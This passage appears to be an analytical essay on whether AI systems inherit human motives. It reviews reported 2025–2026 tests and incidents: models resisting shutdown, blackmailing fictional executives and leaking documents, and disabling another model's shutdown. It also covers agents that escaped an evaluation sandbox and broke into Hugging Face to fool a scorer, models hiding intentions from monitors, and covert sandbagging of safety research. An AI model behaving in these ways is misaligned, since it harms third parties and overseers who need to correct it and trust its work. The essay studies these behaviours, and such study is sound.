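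In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a strawman. He quotes Yudkowsky's reply that a superintelligence with a hundred goals would behave like one that wanted only paperclips, and that writers use a single goal because it is easier to explain. Mowshowitz adds that power helps an agent achieve any goals it does not directly contradict, and is especially useful to an agent that does not yet know what it will want. He doesn't think the argument requires cold calculation, since an AI that tried to be virtuous could also conclude that it would do more good with more power.

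Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals an AI has doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. An AI that wants paperclips and staples has as much use for other people's metal as one that wants only paperclips. But many of the motives in human writing concern other people, and these can change what an agent is willing to do, as Thorstad's scruples stop him from robbing a bank. An AI that also had a strong dislike of coercion might be less of a threat to people. Amodei's argument therefore depends on which motives a model inherits and how strong they are, and it is weaker where he relies on their number.

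Mowshowitz also expects the complexity to disappear. He thinks a complicated psychology is a way of coping with limitations, so a sufficiently advanced AI would "get over it" and act optimally, much as people do when they become very good at something. The comparison supports only part of this. A chess master makes fewer impulsive moves than a beginner but does not care any less about her children. Greater ability might well remove an AI's inconsistencies without removing its concern for people. But it would force the AI to settle conflicts between motives that a less capable system can leave unresolved, and nobody knows which motives it would then follow.

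Amodei thinks that some of the strange behaviour that training produces will be persistent and coherent, that some of it will be destructive, and that the combination becomes dangerous as models get more capable. A model trained on science fiction in which AI rebels might come to expect that it will rebel too. It might decide that humanity deserves extermination because people eat animals, or believe that it is in a video game whose goal is to defeat all the other players. It might also have a power-hungry personality, like a person who enjoys being an evil mastermind more than achieving the mastermind's goals. Such a model would resemble the glory-seeking conquistadors more than the coffee robot.

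Amodei compares such an AI to the small fraction of people who do severe harm even though their parents taught them not to hurt anyone. Societies survive such people partly because everyone else is different. AI companies use similar training methods, and many systems may descend from a few base models, so he worries that their characters could fail in the same way at the same time. He thinks the danger is real, but doesn't think it can be shown from first principles to be inevitable or probable. Mowshowitz finds this far too mild, and thinks some systems will inevitably go wrong unless people act to prevent it.

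In February 2026 LeCun argued that language models are unsafe because they imitate people and have no objectives. The claim about imitation is consistent with the experiments on emergent misalignment, in which models picked up human vices by imitating people. The claim about objectives fits agents less well, since an agent that works around obstacles until it finishes a task has an objective in any sense that matters to the people in its way. But LeCun is right that good behaviour in such a system is a learned tendency that no fixed rule guarantees.

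The hard-wired objectives he prefers would be firmer, but they bring back Russell's problem that designers always leave something out. A character learned from human writing covers cases nobody thought to list, such as not turning the sky orange, but it may give way under pressure or in an unfamiliar situation.

### Teaching an AI why

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to make the inherited character more reliable, so that the model would misbehave less in fictional dilemmas where an AI could blackmail people, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas in these tests the model acted as an agent with tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that it treated the unfamiliar situation as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In one test, Claude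 Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good character may have been tied partly to the name.

The most obvious remedy was to train the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on new examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

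Another set of examples worked as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice, so the model never has to resist temptation itself. The quality of the advice mattered a good deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the rate was 19%. The model trained on the advice conversations also did better in a broader audit than models trained on the dilemmas themselves.

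The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. Some stories showed a character setting healthy boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and many had nothing to do with blackmail. In one experiment, training on both the documents and the stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

This is the best evidence so far that developers can strengthen the decent side of what a model takes from human writing, and that explaining why something is wrong works better than only demonstrating good behaviour. But the improved model still chose blackmail in almost one case in five, and the researchers note that their tests cannot rule out catastrophic behaviour in situations they did not think of. They also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so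 the training had evidently taught the models what Claude is like but had not fully taught them that they were Claude.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who wrote *The Persona Selection Model* with Marks and Olah, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey warned that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every new model since Claude Opus 4.5, so the warning presumably applies to models trained with them.

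An AI that is considerate in conversation and during tests may have learned to be considerate only in those settings, much as Pizarro's followers did not keep to their scruples in Peru. Taking power over people would be one of the most unfamiliar situations it could face, and developers cannot safely let it practise.

### What heavier reinforcement learning might change

Developers now put far more effort into reinforcement learning than they did when chatbots were new, because it makes agents better at finishing long tasks. But a model can sometimes earn rewards in ways that a decent character would avoid.

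Marks and colleagues expect the human character to survive further training, partly because a model that has already learned to portray thousands of people, each with aims and plans, can adapt one of them to a new job more easily than it can develop a new kind of agency from nothing. They compare this to evolution turning the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. The developers' demands also mostly suit a human character, since companies want something that answers politely and writes good code.

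But reinforcement learning can create skilled agents without human examples. Programs that began with random settings and no human games have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go, and any goals they have did not come from characters in human writing. With enough reinforcement learning, part of a language model might develop in the same way. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that developers reward for keeping users engaged. It could learn to switch between characters until it found one that the user liked. None of the characters would want to keep the user talking, but the system as a whole would behave as if it wanted to.

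In one of their experiments, the researchers wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between two tasks, and stopped just before the result. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. Asked to continue the user's words, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the network it was built from usually gave each result about an even chance. Either the Assistant's character had influenced the rest of the model's writing, or the network had acquired preferences of its own that happen to match the Assistant's. This preference was a decent one, but a bad preference could affect the model's writing in the same way.

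Post-training grew substantially during 2025. Marks and colleagues did not find that their theory became a worse guide to how models behave, but they think it still could. The experiments on whether good influences last provide little evidence about the most intensive post-training. After pretraining, Tice and colleagues trained their models on examples and comparisons of good and bad answers, without large-scale reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning, but they chose tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

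Heavy reinforcement learning could therefore go wrong in two ways. It could bring out a worse human character, as it did when Claude learned to cheat, and the danger would then resemble that of a human conqueror. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous AI to have familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which researchers would at least know how to look for. Alternatively, it could build goals that belong to no character at all. The coffee robot would then be the better comparison, and human moral writing would offer much less protection.

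These are becoming harder to tell apart from the outside. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers who want to know whether the inherited character still controls the model's behavior will increasingly have to examine the network's internal activity.

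## What tests and incidents show about the motives of AI

Researchers cannot yet reliably read an AI's motives from its internal activity, so most of the evidence comes from behaviour. Since 2025, models have sabotaged their own shutdown in tests, blackmailed fictional executives and escaped the environments developers built to contain them. A conquistador in their position might have done the same, but the models' behaviour has at least four possible explanations. A model might have a drive to survive, as animals do, or it might resist shutdown only because it has a task to finish. It might also be playing a part it learned from fiction, or be confused about which of its instructions takes priority.

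Researchers can test why a model resists shutdown by changing one condition at a time. A model that resists in order to finish a task should stop resisting once the task is done, while a model with a drive to survive should continue. If the model resists because it misunderstood its instructions, explaining them should end the resistance.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, it told them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it got round the shutdown and answered more problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

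Thorstad is not surprised that the models resisted shutdown, since they had a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He finds it more surprising that simple instructions did not always stop them. When Palisade told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instruction added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, however, reports that stricter prompting raised Grok 4's rate from 93% to 97%. Palisade varied the position of the instruction as well as its wording, which may explain the difference.

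Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting the model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem and so triggered the shutdown. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version of the test | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No warning about shutdown | 7% |
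| Advance warning that a shutdown message might appear and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown comes before everything else, and of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model also learns that a newer model will replace it after its own deletion | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The last two results are strong evidence against a survival drive as the main cause. With such a drive, the model should have resisted shutdown most when it faced deletion, and it should have kept resisting after the maths was finished. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in these versions, in 500 runs each. Gemini's written reasoning is further evidence against a survival drive. When it failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote that it had to complete its task or avoid losing its progress. Its reasoning also often raised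 the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Google DeepMind's team accepts that resistance could return in a modified test and does not rule out a mild preference for survival. But the team thinks the experiment is better evidence of accident risk, in which unclear instructions lead to unintended harm, than of a model pursuing its own agenda.

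In the discussion below the article, a commenter objected that the team had found instrumental convergence and given it another name. The commenter argued that the models had worked out that shutdown would stop them from finishing their task, and had acted on it. A clear order outweighed that reasoning without removing it, the commenter said, and nobody can write an order against every harmful thing an AI might find useful. One of the researchers replied that the results fit narrow reasoning about one task and added no evidence that training had taught the models to preserve themselves in general. The commenter answered that narrow reasoning was enough to worry about, because a more capable AI would apply it to more tasks.

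They both think the models resisted mainly to complete a task, which supports Russell's side of the coffee debate. But Russell's robot cared only about coffee, while these models also cared about following instructions, and one clear sentence was usually enough to stop them resisting. The maths test can't show whether that will stay true as training makes models more determined to finish long tasks.

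Thorstad also objects to using such results as evidence of existential risk, because nothing in Palisade's test could hurt anybody. To show that people could not stop an AI in time, a test would have to show that the AI resists shutdown when its own actions are about to cause a catastrophe. A model that avoids shutdown to finish some math problems might accept it when lives are at stake, if it cares about people. This is a fair point about most models, but an AI about to cause a catastrophe would not be typical, and it might have got that far because it cared too little about people.

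### Blackmail with and without a conflict of goals

For Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put 16 models from several companies into simulated offices. In the best-known scenario, a model that handles a company's email finds messages showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), the models did harm under enough pressure, to achieve their goals or to stay in operation.

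The researchers tested these two causes separately. In one version, the company planned to replace the model with one that would pursue the same goal. Nearly all the models still resorted to blackmail at least some of the time. In another version, nobody threatened the model, but the company no longer pursued the goal it had originally given the model, and the model could advance that goal by leaking confidential documents. LawAI reports that all 16 models did so in at least some runs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked them 4% of the time and GPT-4o 6%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models did so 99% or 100% of the time. When there was neither a threat nor a goal conflict, the models almost never misbehaved.

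The best evidence for a survival drive in these tests is that models resorted to blackmail even when their successor shared their goals. A robot whose only goal was to get coffee delivered would have no reason to disable its off switch if another robot were about to bring the coffee. The models' survival was not at stake when they leaked information, so the leaks are instead evidence that models can betray a company to serve a goal.

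Confusion explains less here than it did in the maths test. Lynch and colleagues found that explicit instructions against such behaviour made it less common but did not stop it. One leading model leaked the documents 4% of the time and another 100%, which would be hard to explain if any sufficiently intelligent system would leak them. The difference probably comes from how their developers trained them.

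Test results also depend on how strongly the prompt stresses a goal. According to Fortune (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when prompts did not emphasise the goal. Businesses hardly ever add such emphasis to their prompts. This suggests that ordinary users would see blackmail less often than the 2025 tests implied, though an AI company running thousands of agents on hard problems may well tell them that success is important.

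Another experiment found resistance to shutdown without any such emphasis. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and colleagues there and at Santa Cruz gave models the chance to protect a different model. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had worked well with before. It had no obvious reason to do this for its own survival or its task. According to a second article in Fortune (2026), the researchers' possible explanations include a pattern learned from human writing about protecting friends and strangers, a general dislike of harming other agents, and "AI solidarity".

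Loyalty of this kind, though appealing in a person, would weaken one of Carlsmith's hopes about AI, that powerful systems will hold one another in check. An AI guard that won't switch off another AI can do little to restrain it.

### Models that continue the story

Krier and Boudry offer a different explanation for the blackmail. They argue that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would do. A model placed in a romance will likewise declare undying love, which people don't take as evidence that it is in love. The email scenario does read like a thriller, with a deadline, a secret and a chance to do harm, and it gives the model very little else to do.

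Some evidence supports them. Models blackmailed less after Kutasov and colleagues trained them partly on stories about admirable AI characters. Gemini also suspected that its shutdown message was a puzzle, which suggests that models try to work out what kind of scene they are in.

One result from *Agentic Misalignment* seems to count against the view that the models were only playing a role. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 55.1% of the time when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was in a test. A model that was only playing a role should not become more ruthless when it thinks the situation is real. However, characters in thrillers also believe that their situation is real, so the model's statement might have been part of the role.

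Boudry also argues more generally that language models show only the appearance of deception, though he accepts that the appearance can be worrying enough. In biology, he writes, deception is false information that benefits the deceiver's survival or reproduction. A moth with misleading wing patterns understands nothing, but its genes spread if the trick works. The future of a language model in use does not depend on whether it fools anybody.

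This view is right about a single conversation but leaves out training. Developers reinforce whatever behavior earns a reward, so a trick that fools the grader becomes more common in later versions of the model. This can happen even if no individual model aims to spread the trick. It also makes little difference to the people affected whether an AI that seizes control is sincere.

The storytelling explanation matters more for predicting when an AI will misbehave. If models misbehave because a situation resembles a thriller, most office work would be safe, and developers could give the models better characters. If they misbehave because it helps them finish a task, they could do so in an ordinary setting, as a large number of agents did in July 2026.

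### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, using an evaluation called ExploitGym. In each task, the model must retrieve a hidden answer by exploiting a particular software flaw. OpenAI had turned off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

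In its first account, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and said they went to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, in its own investigation, counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days and found that the aim was to steal solutions.

Fuller accounts published in August describe a stranger aim. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that some of them may be impossible. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed with each other. The agents were supposed to work separately, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had set up a shared message board and that about 700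 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

Within hours the agents had found a way to work out the hidden answers without doing the tasks. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, 66 wanted credentials or other shared resources, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications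 in detail.

OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to defeat. They could have submitted their answers and received full marks, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

A survival drive explains the agents' behavior very badly. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their runs, so that others could learn something about the scorer. One volunteer was asked in a message to confirm that it accepted "permadeath". An agent with a large budget of computing time left was reluctant at first, then concluded that its chances were already close to zero and wrote "Sacrifice rational." Some hesitated to give up their remaining time, but they mainly stood to lose a chance at the task.

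The agents were not confused about what OpenAI wanted. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and Wijk and colleagues found none that had decided the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing.

Fiction may have influenced the agents' style. They called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", and reacted to finding the message board with "OH MY GOD!" But nobody had put them in a story about rebellious machines, and their goal, a high exam mark, is an unusual one for a fictional villain. One reader of Boudry's essay cited the incident against his claim that AI has no lasting goals, pointing out that the agents had run for longer than usual and that the length of task an agent can handle keeps growing.

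The best explanation is that the agents were trying to pass the test and treated everything else as a means to that end. This is the closest real events have come to the coffee robot and to Bostrom's prediction that agents with different goals will seek the same resources. Agents with hundreds of different tasks collected passwords and access that might be useful for any of them. OpenAI reports that some stopped considering what would help their own task and tried to make the group more capable. One noted that its original task had been an exploit challenge but that it had "diverged". The East India Company's ambitions in Bengal grew in a similar way.

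The comparison has limits. The agents did not try to rule anyone, they got in each other's way, and Hugging Face locked them out within days. The agents tried hard to deceive the scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records, though the investigators saw only small trials of this. The investigators found little sign that the agents tried to deceive people, but warned that they could have missed some attempts.

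Ethical concerns also influenced some agents, but inconsistently. Some read the message board, called the activity unethical and left. Another asked the group for consent to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. A second agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first obeyed, even though it was already using a computer that the agents had broken into. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to run its code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. In all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did.

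So the agents had absorbed moral ideas, and a few acted on them, but most set them aside when faced with a difficult task and the example of their peers, much as Pizarro's followers set aside their scruples in Peru.

OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. Its technical report describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar cheating more likely later. Cheating and probing of forbidden parts of the system both increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. Developers rewarded success, and the model became very unwilling to fail. This required neither an evolved drive nor a story about evil machines. The model's surroundings also mattered. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, its normal ChatGPT set-up reduced the tendency to break into other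 systems more than a hundredfold.

### Newer models and their suspicion of tests

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra behaved much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at least in tests. When OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond what it had authorised, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic reports a similar improvement. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Claude Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

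Judging by these figures, a more capable model is not necessarily more inclined to break out. Mythos 5.2 is better than Mythos 5 at finding weaknesses in software but makes far less unauthorised use of them. Developers can evidently reduce this behaviour through training within a few months.

Newer models are more likely to notice that they are being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and said that this tendency makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, thought the model's awareness of being tested made the results much less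 useful.

Suspecting a test is not a sign of bad intentions, since a well-behaved model would notice the same clues. The trouble is that good behaviour then says less about the model. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model is a schemer, which behaves well whenever it suspects a test and badly whenever it doesn't. If it suspects one 96% of the time, then after it passes a single test the chance that it is a schemer is

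0.1 × 0.96 / (0.1 × 0.96 + 0.9) ≈ 9.6%,

which is hardly any lower than before. Fifty passes would reduce it to about 1.4%, but only if the schemer overlooked tests at random. If a few kinds of test never fooled it, repeating them would add nothing.

The Hugging Face agents show that knowing about a test can also make an AI behave worse. They knew they were being evaluated, and they broke into another company's systems because they were so focused on their score. An AI that wants to please a scorer may cheat when the score depends only on the result, but behave well when it thinks the scorer is grading its conduct. Astra's score of 0% could reflect better values, or a better understanding of what OpenAI was now looking for.

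Researchers could tell these apart more easily if they could trust the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports that when researchers instructed Astra to hide its intentions from the systems that monitor this reasoning, it could do so. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Confidence in Astra therefore depends heavily on its motives being good.

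### A model with ethical doubts

A finding from November 2026 fits none of the four motives. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the tasks described as safety research and about 16% in the others. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

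The drop went along with ethical doubts about the work, and Astra was not protecting itself or trying too hard to finish the task. Many of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says that openly refusing those tasks would arguably have been right. No obvious confusion about instructions explains why a model would make up obstacles. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

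Optimists hope that an AI trained on human writing will have a conscience. Astra may have something like one, and acted on it by misleading the people in charge. A human employee who disapproves of a project might do the same, and many people would sympathise. But men who were sure they were serving God did plenty of harm during the conquests, and an AI that secretly overrules its developers for moral reasons is safe only when its moral judgement is good. The experiment also shows why the list of possible motives has to stay open, since researchers who looked only for a survival drive or a tendency to cheat would have missed this one.

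The evidence still falls far short of showing a plot. Astra did poor work on some tasks but, as far as OpenAI reported, did not try to gain anything by it. The secrecy is worrying because developers plan to use AI to help make later AI safe, and they would need to know when the AI helping them was holding back.

### Behaviour before takeover is possible

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld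 from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The limited ability of current models is a good reason to expect no catastrophe now, but not to expect none later. It also limits what anyone can learn from their behaviour. On Carlsmith's account, an AI with bad goals would, like one with good goals, leave people in charge while an attempt at takeover was likely to fail. The two could behave identically until one of them had a realistic chance of taking over, and no model in these tests had such a chance.

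The bad behaviour is just as hard to extrapolate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to score well on an evaluation, and OpenAI's next model did nothing similar in tests. A far more capable system might not have this fault, or it might have it and pursue a larger goal with better planning. The incident doesn't show which is more likely, because training methods will change along with capability.

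Researchers could address this with a test in which a very capable AI believes that it could take over, but they would have to fool a system that is better than they are at spotting inconsistencies. Present models already suspect that most of the scenarios they meet are tests. If the AI were fooled, the researchers would depend on their containment to stop any real escape attempt, and in July 2026 OpenAI's containment failed to stop agents that were trying to get a better score.
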